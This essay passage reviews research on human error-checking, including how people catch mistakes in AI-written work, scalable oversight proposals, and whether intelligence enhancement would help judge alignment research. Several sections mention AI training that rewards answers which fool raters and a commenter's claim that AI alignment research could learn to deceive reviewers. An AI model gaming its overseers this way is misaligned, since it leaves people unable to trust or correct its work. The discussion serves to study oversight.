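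Mars collects earlier research in support, such as a finding that surgeons recommended operations much more often than internists did for the same cases. This shows that specialists differ, but we would need to know which patients needed surgery to say who was wrong. Mars has no new data and says that an experiment is still to come. It is plausible that a good chemist would be overconfident when reviewing a biology paper, but much less certain that she would do worse than someone who knew neither subject.

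There is stronger evidence that a familiar solution can keep people from noticing a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In experiments published in 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players positions with a well-known winning method and a shorter, less familiar one, and asked for the quickest win. Many players found the familiar method and missed the shorter one. They said they were still searching for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares relevant to the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar method no longer worked, players of the same standard found the shorter win.

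The effect was large, reducing the players to about the level of players three standard deviations below them in skill. The experiments show that a good player with a satisfactory answer can believe she is still looking for a better one when she isn't. They don't show that expertise makes people inflexible, because the effect weakened as skill rose and the very best players largely escaped it.

A checker could make the same mistake after finding one plausible explanation for an odd result, or after recognising a standard type of proof and reading the rest as if it followed the usual steps. Nobody in these experiments was checking someone else's work, so this is an inference.

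### Referees and welcome results

Experienced referees seem less critical of a paper that reports a positive result. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent 210 referees at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a report of a randomised trial. The versions had identical methods, but one reported that the treatment had worked and the other that it had made no difference. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, referees were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication, gave its methods higher scores, and found fewer errors in it.

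The last result matters most here because it means that the same people could have found more errors than they reported in the positive version. Each referee received a version at random, so the difference was not due to their knowledge or intelligence.

It is harder to say why referees reported more flaws in the version with the null result. They may read a null result with more suspicion, looking for a reason why the treatment didn't appear to work. Some of that is sensible, since a badly run trial can hide a real benefit. But a badly run trial can also produce a false benefit, so referees should have been as careful with the positive version. They may also have noticed the same flaws in both versions and mentioned them only in the one they meant to criticise. The summary gives no false-alarm rates, so we can't rule out that they were simply readier to complain about the null version.

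This trial resembles the studies in which ability made no difference to bias, because each referee saw one version and had no reason to suspect that the result had influenced her. Emerson and colleagues did not measure the referees' ability, so we don't know whether more intelligent referees were less affected.

### One's own text

Writers often say that they can't see their own typing errors. This may be because people remember text better when they have produced it themselves, so a writer may read what she remembers writing instead of what is on the page. Earlier researchers reported that people proofread their own writing less well than other people's.

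Two recent eye-tracking experiments did not confirm that people are worse at finding errors in their own text. The first found no disadvantage. In the second, people studied their text until they were overfamiliar with it, and even then the disadvantage was weak and not statistically significant.

Eye-tracking experiments tend to use few people, and a small sample could miss a modest effect. It could also produce a large effect by chance, which may have happened in the earlier work. The experiments confirmed that readers miss wrong words more often than misspelled ones. A wrong word is a small error that stands out only to someone following the sentence.

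So the better reason for a writer to have someone else check her work is that the other person is less likely to share her assumptions or to want her conclusion to be true, not that she can't see her own slips.

### Which of these faults would more intelligence reduce?

More intelligence would probably help most on problems with plausible wrong answers, particularly when the checker is told what to doubt. If the correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and performance on such problems were entirely causal, 15 more IQ points would make a person about half a standard deviation better at them. Part of the correlation may instead come from something else, such as schooling that improves both.

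Overconfidence might also fall, if only because more able people get more answers right. I expect resolution to change less, because it seems to depend on the field. The best chess players' resistance to fixation also came from their skill at chess, and the researchers didn't show that general intelligence would give the same protection.

The evidence on myside bias gives little support to the idea that more intelligent people would notice their own rationalising. They would find more flaws overall, but would still go easier on work they liked. To reduce this bias, an editor could ask referees to judge the methods before they see the results, or choose two referees who want opposite conclusions. Both approaches would still need testing, but they address the cause of the bias, which higher ability doesn't seem to change.

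## Who catches the mistakes in work produced by AI?

Human checkers' weaknesses, such as going easier on results they like, probably carry over to work produced by AI. But this work lacks some of the clues that checkers use to find mistakes, and there is far more of it. Researchers have begun to count the errors people catch in it. Most of their studies are small and tested only experts, so they are better evidence of how well experts do than of whether knowledge or intelligence is the reason.

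### What is different about AI's mistakes

A student who makes a mistake in a proof often also misuses terms or writes clumsy notation, and these signs of weak understanding show a reader where to check carefully. A large language model, however, can present a wrong answer in prose as orderly as that of a right one. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how the length of AI answers affects people's ability to find errors, warns that incorrect answers may look authoritative at first glance. Extra text can also hide errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which examined AI answers to questions about scholarly papers, some wrong answers included background material that obscured the main error and made checking harder.

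Readers can't count on knowing that AI wrote the text, either. In one study reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones, a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.5. Recognising AI authorship is a different task from finding errors, but referees can't choose to read AI-written papers more carefully if they don't know which ones they are.

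AI makes some of the same mistakes that people do. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students consulted ChatGPT about reasoning problems, and a third of its final recommendations were wrong. The errors were typically plausible, such as reading too much into a graph or overlooking a background frequency. A student who tends to neglect background frequencies would see nothing wrong with the second kind of error.

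Training can make an AI's mistakes harder to catch. Developers train many models partly on people's ratings, which rewards the answers raters prefer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that this method assumes raters can judge reliably. If they can't, a wrong answer that looks right gets as much reward as a right one, and the errors that survive training may be the ones raters tend to miss. The problem would grow as AI systems become more capable than the people rating them.

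*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code by human developers with code from three AI models. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human code was more complex and had more maintainability problems. A reviewer who assumes that simple code is safe may therefore do worse on AI-written programs. She may also have no colleague who knows the code.

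The volume of work to check also matters. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. The mathematician Henry Cohn warned in September 2026 that people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them shift a great deal of work onto other researchers. Checkers of any ability will miss more errors when they have less time per item, as the reviewers of large code changes did.

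### What able outsiders can and can't do

The best-known comparison of experts with skilled people from outside their field is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions where they later recognised their mistakes. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could use the web freely.

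Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people either knew the answer or guessed, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. The outsiders were probably not much less intelligent than the experts, so most of the gap probably comes from knowledge, though neither group took an intelligence test. The writers also aimed for questions that outsiders would get wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions from the same fields.

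GPQA is now mostly of historical interest as a test of AI. When it came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong. By late 2025 developers were reporting scores above 90% for their best models. Suppose an expert is right 74% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it will be the model about three times out of four. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would end up with worse answers than the model's alone.

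However, GPQA tested whether people could answer questions, not whether they could check answers, and checking may need less. Yin and colleagues observe that a specialist can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease but have no idea what the patient does have. They use this to estimate how often an AI system is right when nobody can answer the questions. Each question goes to a specialist in one of its K options, chosen at random, who says whether that option is correct. If it is not, and the AI's answer is also wrong, there is one chance in K − 1 that the AI chose the option the specialist ruled out. The AI's accuracy is therefore

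A = (K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the option ruled out. With four options, an AI that avoided it 90% of the time would be right 70% of the time. The method needs about 3.9 times as many judgements as it would if the specialists knew the answers. It also gives only an overall score. A specialist can spot a wrong answer that falls within her own field, but a wrong answer in someone else's field will get past her.

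Some errors can't be detected without knowledge of the field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models looked for bugs planted in short programs. Claude, Anthropic's model, caught every textbook bug, such as a mishandled leap year. The researchers then planted bugs that were wrong only by a convention of the field, such as dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 when insurers use the actual number of days. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. A human reviewer would face the same difficulty, because nothing in the code shows that 365 is wrong. Even a very intelligent person who had never worked in insurance would have no reason to question it.

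A very small test on people showed a similar pattern. Before an experiment on AI agents, Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, asked a programmer and two clinical psychologists to find problems in a software specification. Only the programmer noticed a planted security flaw, while all three raised concerns about how the software monitored employees. One paragraph of the specification promised to process data both within a second and once every 24 hours, and nobody clearly identified the contradiction. Three people are too few to support a general conclusion, but the test illustrates that a technical background does not guarantee that someone will notice a contradiction.

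### How many planted errors do people catch?

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience each rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, recorded how much they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with scores that were at least two points higher or lower. They warned the raters that the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them that some scores had been altered.

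Raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors by disagreeing with the false score, and they wrongly disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They were somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Even a false-alarm rate of 10% is a burden when errors are rare. If 50 of an AI system's 1,000 judgements were wrong, a checker with these rates would catch 22 of them but also flag 95 correct ones.

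The raters revised 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI judgement without changing their own rating. But the raters had already scored each video before seeing the AI's score, so a rater who thought the AI was wrong had good reason to keep her own. The low revision rate would be more worrying if they had seen the AI's score before forming their own opinion, as most people who check AI work do.

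The experiment shows little about the role of knowledge because the researchers excluded planted errors that only someone who knew the subject could identify. One unplanned case suggests that this omission mattered. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but DNA is copied earlier. The AI system noticed the mistake, while all 12 raters accepted the video's explanation as essentially correct, though one wrote that they didn't know enough to judge it. The raters had the right experience for assessing teaching but were not matched to the subject of each video.

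One researcher also decided the correct scores, and so what counted as an error, after seeing the raters' and the AI's comments. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the scores were a matter of opinion. The figures are best treated as a rough guide to how often people object when an AI's judgement is badly wrong.

### Ability, or the habit of checking?

Dong and colleagues did not give the raters a reasoning test, so we can't tell whether better reasoners caught more mistakes. Other researchers have looked at reading habits and attitudes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people used a language model to write summaries, plan trips and answer quizzes. The researchers had inserted plausible misinformation into the model. People who relied on the model too much tended to copy whole paragraphs without working to understand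 the task, and they sometimes accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it. More careful users made sure they understood the task and went through the material in detail.

The hesitation suggests that some people sensed a problem but didn't follow it up. More knowledge would not necessarily have helped them. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, are more likely to rely too heavily on AI. But others may also accept an answer unchecked when a task demands more time or attention than they have. Need for cognition is an attitude, and it may be a better predictor of who checks an answer than of who would find the mistakes if they checked.

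Reasoning ability should still matter when someone does check. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* describes an employee assessment based on fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The rationale is that fluid reasoning helps people detect inconsistencies and decide whether a recommendation follows from the evidence. This is consistent with the finding that people with higher ability spot more flaws in experiments. But fluid reasoning would not help an employee notice an invented fact that fits the rest of the answer.

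People's trust in the source can also change their answers. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, people judged whether ready-made answers to problems like the bat-and-ball problem were correct, and attributing an answer to ChatGPT affected whether they accepted it. So some of the differences between checkers may come from their threshold for flagging an AI's answer rather than from their sensitivity.

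### Experts judging AI research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents, which can run experiments and write up the results, the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of AI use, plus computing time. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference. These reviewers had already spent months on the same question, so they knew far more about it than the raters in the video experiment knew about theirs.

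The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent had tested a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. A reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An intelligent reader from outside the field might well have noticed it, since the conclusion is much broader than the evidence. The same reviewer objected that the agent had mostly repeated earlier work, a problem that only someone who knows that work could recognise.

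AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents sent drafts to an AI subagent for fifteen rounds of review, and it never recommended acceptance. But its reviews mixed serious problems with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the work. The human experts' advantage was more in knowing which problems were fatal than in noticing them. It is also unclear how well the AI reviewers could judge quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

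Kirgis and colleagues looked for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results and found nothing significant. Instead, the agents started with attractive claims and dropped them after experiments that were often too small to be conclusive. One reviewer found the agents' writing "dense and heavily hedged", and the researchers had to ask for more readable versions. So AI research can be hard to check because the writing is obscure, as well as because it is deceptively fluent.

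The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. There were also only two papers, with faults plain enough that less specialised researchers might have rejected them too. A comparison with such researchers would have shown how much the reviewers' months of work on the question had helped them. Stronger models have appeared since, and if their mistakes are subtler, specialised knowledge may matter more.

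### Experts judging AI criticisms

AI systems also review papers written by people, and experts must then judge whether the AI's criticisms are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their fields from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and three AI models. The scientists spent 469 hours on the task and also named the best and worst human referee for each paper.

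| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Average significance (0 to 2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92% | 1.39 | 48% |
| Worst human referee | 79% | 1.30 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 50% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human referee, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In the last column, GPT-5.2 did better than the best referee, and the other two models did not reliably differ from that referee. The models may have scored high partly because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas the human referees had no limit and made about nine on average. The limit probably led the models to leave out trivial points.

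Twenty-six percent of the AI criticisms matched nothing that any human referee had raised, and 82% of these were correct. Many of the models' strengths were in time-consuming work, such as reading the papers' computer code and checking statistical assumptions. One scientist commented that checking code would take too long to do regularly.

The AI models' most common weakness was not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who assessed this criticism agreed that the information was missing, but explained that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps it internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. Someone from another field might have thought the criticism was devastating. The models also reported things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 reported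 that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction over several lines.

The scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong, even though they knew the field. For 908 of the criticisms, two scientists independently judged whether each was correct, and they gave the same verdict 86% of the time. But they accepted most criticisms, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28. If the scientists in each pair were about equally strict, then when one called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. Checking an AI reviewer's comments is therefore a separate skill, which even matched specialists don't seem to exercise consistently.

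### What AI checkers leave for people

AI checkers can find many errors that referees missed. Bianchi and colleagues ran one, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, on 2,500 published AI papers. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%), most of them minor. They also inserted 90 errors into their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them, with the highest rate for mathematics (67%) and the lowest for cross-references (54%). If the 83% and 60% rates hold for natural errors across the whole collection, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes.

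The people in this study only had to decide whether a specific claim was true, such as that a proof on a certain page misuses a theorem. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judging such a claim is easier than finding the error, using an AI model instead of people. The model judged whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems, then individual errors proposed in those solutions. Given one flawed and one sound item, it would rate the flawed one as worse 68% of the time in the first task and 90% in the second. If people gain as much, an AI that proposes errors could help someone who knows enough to evaluate them but would not have found them.

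AI review can also produce more comments than a person can easily check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. At five minutes each, someone would need more than four hours to check the comments on one paper. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms, and the papers may have had real faults besides the planted ones.

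All the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the eleven listed systems and settings would almost certainly have caught all 100, so they share some blind spots. Kim and colleagues similarly found that two AI reviewers of the same paper made matching criticisms about six times as often as two human referees did. Adding a person to several AI reviewers is therefore likely to help more than adding another AI reviewer, provided the person doesn't have the same blind spots.

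When AI filters the work first, people see fewer items to check. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of AI-produced solutions an expert has to read for each sound one she finds:

number read = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

Here p is the share of solutions that are sound, R is the share of flawed solutions that the filter rejects, and F is the share of sound solutions that it rejects. Suppose one solution in 20 is sound and the filter rejects 5% of the sound ones. On their research-level problems, a filter that asked a model to judge each solution repeatedly rejected about 36% of the flawed solutions, and their own method, which proposes errors and then tests them, rejected 58%. The expert would have to read about 14 solutions with the first filter and about nine with the second. The real reduction in reading may be smaller, because the researchers set the filters' thresholds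 on the same data.

Even with the better filter, nearly nine in ten of the solutions that reach the expert would be flawed, and the AI would have missed those flaws. She would read less, but each error would be harder to spot. Her hit rate would probably fall for this reason alone, and an employer who compared it with her earlier record might wrongly conclude that she had become careless. Because the simpler errors would already be gone, she would also get less practice at finding errors of any kind.

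Neither people nor AI caught everything in the hardest cases. Nie and colleagues' system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that they reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the preprints' main conclusions still held. In another paper, the system found a mistake that both human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

### Noticing what isn't there

All seven of the errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were places where he had deleted something the paper needed. In one case, he removed the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they had measured. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak suggests that a careful reviewer would ask about the missing statements, but he didn't test any human reviewers. He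 had also turned to deletions because the models found his first set of errors too easily, so the result partly reflects his choice of difficult errors.

Field knowledge seems particularly useful for noticing omissions, because nothing on the page is wrong and the reader has to know what a paper of this kind should contain. In the particle physics case, the scientist could dismiss the criticism only because he or she knew what such papers normally leave out. An outsider who asked about everything that might be missing would catch more omissions, but would also raise many false alarms.

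However, a checklist can supply some of this knowledge, as it did for the beginners who checked reports of medical trials. Their checklist's questions were based on what medical researchers had already agreed such a report should include. A checklist for psychology papers could just as easily include a question about advance registration, and AI systems using it might have caught some of the seven.

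Reasoning can reveal other omissions. Litvak also removed a required statistical transformation from a meta-analysis and, from another paper, the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. A reader who tries to redo the calculation will find that she can't, even if she has never seen this type of paper. Finding such gaps takes time and the habit of reworking results, which readers of the heart-failure paper rarely did. Intelligence probably helps more in finding a gap in an argument or calculation, while knowledge helps more in noticing that a disclosure or control the field expects is missing. Researchers could test this on people by giving the papers with Litvak's errors to psychologists and to equally able researchers from other fields.

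## How much would raising checkers' intelligence by a few standard deviations help?

Journals can only choose referees from people who already exist, but some researchers who worry about advanced AI want to make people more intelligent than anyone is now, partly so that those people could judge AI alignment research that nobody can reliably judge today. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

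### What supporters of enhancement claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they say that alignment looks solvable in principle, but that if people today believed they had solved it, their belief would not be good evidence that they had, because they are not intelligent enough.

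Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold with nuclear physics ought to feel different from merely believing that one knows how, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Scientists still cling to pet theories until experiments force them to let go. In most fields a wrong theory leads to some failed experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that a wrong theory of alignment could kill everyone, so researchers would have to be right the first time.

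They suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they might not be systematically overconfident in difficult new fields, and they would succeed when they expected to. This claim is mainly about knowing how sure to be (calibration and resolution) and only indirectly about the share of errors a checker finds. The two are connected because being sure of a solution for good reason means having looked for its flaws and not missed any that matter.

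Yudkowsky and Soares are uncertain whether enhancement will work. They say that a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades, which is one reason they want AI development to stop first. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on their site, describes one or two steps beyond Einstein as a modest improvement.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and writes as tsvibt, sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion is that far above the mean. Six standard deviations is already about one in a billion, or eight people alive today, so nobody could calibrate a test at that level. He is less hopeful about adults, and puts the optimistic ceiling for editing genes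 in the brain at two or three standard deviations. He thinks changing the genome before birth could achieve much more, but the children would have to grow up before they could check anything.

tsvibt gives his main argument in a later essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). People trying to build powerful AI can fail repeatedly and learn from each failure. People trying to make superintelligence safe may get only one attempt, so they have to work out in advance what the first group can learn by trial and error. More intelligence should therefore help the second group more. He also offers a "reversal test". Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the best one, so raising it would probably help.

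The reversal test is an argument about whether raising intelligence would help or hurt. It would hold equally well if three extra standard deviations made checkers 1% better or ten times better. Benson-Tilsen also accepts the objection that some of the extra geniuses would work on building dangerous AI, though he thinks the benefits are larger.

### Tests, formal methods, or neither

Whether a checker needs to be highly intelligent depends on what other evidence she has. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can check it.

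| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A clear measurement improves | Lowering how often a model cheats on its tasks |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
| "Conceptual research" | Thinking and arguing about it | Plans for systems that do not exist yet |

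Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an example of the first kind in August 2026. It had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten common failures in AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, without making the models less capable. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. A reader doesn't need exceptional intelligence to see which of two methods closed more of the gap to a perfect score, but may need it to notice that the score no longer measures what it should.

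Mathematics and logic also reduce the dependence on one person's judgement, because anyone with the training can follow the steps. Some proofs have divided professional mathematicians, but mathematicians usually reach agreement.

People checking conceptual research have neither kind of support. Carlsmith puts philosophy, futurism and some political debate in this category, along with much of the work on what it means for an AI to have goals. People in these fields disagree persistently, and he expects conceptual research to be the hardest part of alignment to check. Checking it depends on the quality of the checker's own thinking, so higher intelligence has the most room to help. But researchers have no answer key to measure the improvement against, and checkers get little feedback to learn from.

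Yudkowsky and Soares admire Einstein for reaching general relativity by hard thinking, with little evidence to guide him. Carlsmith doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Wai and Brown (2021) make a similar point in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, that Einstein's thought experiments became a true scientific advance only because the evidence supported them. His case shows that someone can be right with little evidence. To know whether people like him can tell when they are right, one would also need to count the equally gifted people who were just as sure of theories that failed, and those failures are seldom well known.

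### Helping the checker instead

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, works on giving people better tools for checking. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argues that judging work is generally easier than producing it. A buyer can choose between two smartphones without being able to build either. Finding every bug in a large program is hard, but if an AI assistant identifies the line that fails and the input that triggers the failure, a programmer can confirm it quickly. In one experiment he describes, people found more flaws in written summaries when they had critiques from a language model, though he calls the effect subtle.

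Leike would extend this in levels. People check the simplest work unaided. They then train an assistant on tasks they can check, use it to help them check harder work, and repeat. According to Leike, the second level alone would make available all alignment research with no flaw a person could confirm once it was pointed out.

He acknowledges that it is hard to know when to trust the assistant. The programmer also learns nothing from a confirmed bug about the bugs that neither she nor the assistant noticed. Judging work is not always easier than producing it. For example, a forger who has seen someone's signature may copy it more easily than an official can detect the copy. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that the same is true of alignment research by AI, because training on reviewers' approval also rewards fooling them.

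In *Alignment is not solved*, a later post, Leike expects automated alignment researchers to arrive gradually, as improvements to existing models, but he allows that progress might depend on research taste, which nobody knows how to evaluate reliably. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that alignment contains many "fuzzy" tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so AI research will contain errors that nobody detects, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their co-author Jacob Pfau adds, in a reply to Leike under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, that similar AI models will tend to make the same fuzzy errors, so they can't be relied on to correct each other.

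Leike and the supporters of enhancement agree that present researchers may be unable to solve alignment unaided in the time available. They disagree about whether a person of present ability can recognise a serious flaw after someone points it out. A good assistant could make up for a good deal of intelligence if she can, but not if she would misunderstand the objection or find a clever reply to it.

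### What a gain of three standard deviations might look like

None of the studies of referees, auditors or code reviewers described so far tested people before and after a gain in intelligence. It is still possible to assume a relation between intelligence and error detection and work out what it implies. A simple one is

P(catch) = Φ(a + b·z)

P(catch) is the chance that a checker catches a given error, and z is her gain in intelligence, in standard deviations. Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a proportion, the reverse of the calculation used for d′. In the formula, a is her starting position on the curve, and b is how far each extra standard deviation moves her along it.

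Referees in the *BMJ* trial found an average of 2.58 of nine planted major errors, or 29%, so *a* is about −0.56. The table shows the results for a shallow slope and a steeper one.

| Gain in intelligence | Errors caught if b = 0.1 | Errors caught if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% |
| 1 standard deviation | 32% | 38% |
| 2 standard deviations | 36% | 47% |
| 3 standard deviations | 40% | 57% |

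Adding referees compares well with raising their intelligence. If checkers missed errors independently, two average referees would together find 49% of the errors, and three would find the 64% calculated earlier. Three average referees would therefore find more errors than one referee who had gained 45 IQ points, even on the steeper slope. Three referees with the extra 45 points would find 78% of the errors on the shallow slope and 92% on the steep one.

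Both slopes are assumptions that don't come from research on referees, but they are plausible given correlations measured in other groups. Starting from the average referee, one standard deviation of intelligence would add about 0.3 errors found per paper on the shallow slope and 0.8 on the steep one. Referees' scores on the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9, so these gains correspond to correlations of about 0.16 and 0.40 between intelligence and errors found, if referees' IQs varied as much as everyone else's. The lower correlation equals the average uncorrected correlation between ability and job performance in recent studies, and the higher one is similar to the correlation between soldiers' aptitude and their scores on work-sample tests.

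The figures for two and three referees overstate the benefit of adding people, because real checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that ordinary referees cannot see half of the errors, and that each referee has a 57% chance of catching each of the others. On average, one referee still finds 29% of all the errors, but two together find 41%, three find 46%, and no number of them could find more than 50%. If higher intelligence made some of the unseen errors visible, one enhanced referee could find errors that a hundred ordinary ones would miss. But extra intelligence may not help if referees miss those errors because they all learned the same mistaken assumption.

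The model also leaves out false alarms. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a gain of three standard deviations in intelligence would raise d′ by 0.3 on the shallow slope and 0.75 on the steep one. But if checkers caught more errors partly because they were readier to criticise, their ability to tell flawed work from sound work would improve by less.

This model gives little reason to expect that modestly enhanced people would almost always be right. To catch 90% of the errors in these papers, a single referee would need to gain about 7 standard deviations on the steep slope and 18 on the shallow one. A checker who catches 57% of errors would catch all nine in a paper less than 1% of the time. For modestly enhanced people to almost always be right, the slope would have to be much steeper than these, or become steeper among people more able than today's referees.

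### Beyond the range of the data

If the average referee has an IQ of 125, which is a guess, three more standard deviations would take it to 170. Only about one person in 650,000 scores that high, so a slope estimated from ordinary professionals may not hold at that level.

Comparisons between people are also an uncertain guide to what would happen if the same people became more intelligent. People with high scores have usually had other advantages, such as better schools and more able colleagues, which may partly explain why they check better. Raising someone's intelligence would not provide those advantages, at least at first.

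Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to notice when they are rationalising, but in the studies of myside bias, more intelligent people favoured their own side about as much as everyone else. Those studies covered mostly ordinary levels of ability, so this self-awareness might still appear at much higher levels, though the studies provide no evidence that it would.

### People in the top 1%

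The best evidence that ability keeps mattering at high levels comes from people who scored exceptionally well as children. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth identified many of them by giving 12-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance test, because an ordinary school test would have been too easy to separate the very able from the extremely able.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) compare the top and bottom quarters of the top 1%. In the general population, fewer than 2% earn a doctorate and about 1% obtain a patent. The bottom quarter did both at far higher rates, and the top quarter at higher rates still. The pattern held after researchers controlled for participants' education and the standing of their universities. On a bell curve, the top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135 and its top quarter at about 142, and the average gap between the two groups is only about 11 points.

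Kell (2013) followed 320 people whose scores before age 13 put them in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Makel (2016) reports on a separate group of 259 people with estimated IQs above 160, found by Duke University's talent search. Of the Duke group, 37% had earned doctorates by age 40, 7.5% had tenure at a university and 9% held patents. Using Lubinski and Benbow's base rates, that is more than 18 times the usual rate of doctorates and about nine times the usual rate of patents.

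These groups were not random samples, because families chose to take part in a talent search. But *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that researchers have found the same pattern within the top 1% in random samples too.

Wai and Brown found little consistent evidence for the broader idea that ability stops mattering for creativity above some threshold. Several of the studies that seemed to show a threshold were small, and the location of the threshold varied among them, while several larger studies found none. However, the correlation between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science is a modest 0.19. Most of that research relied on self-reported achievements, and the samples may have suffered from range restriction.

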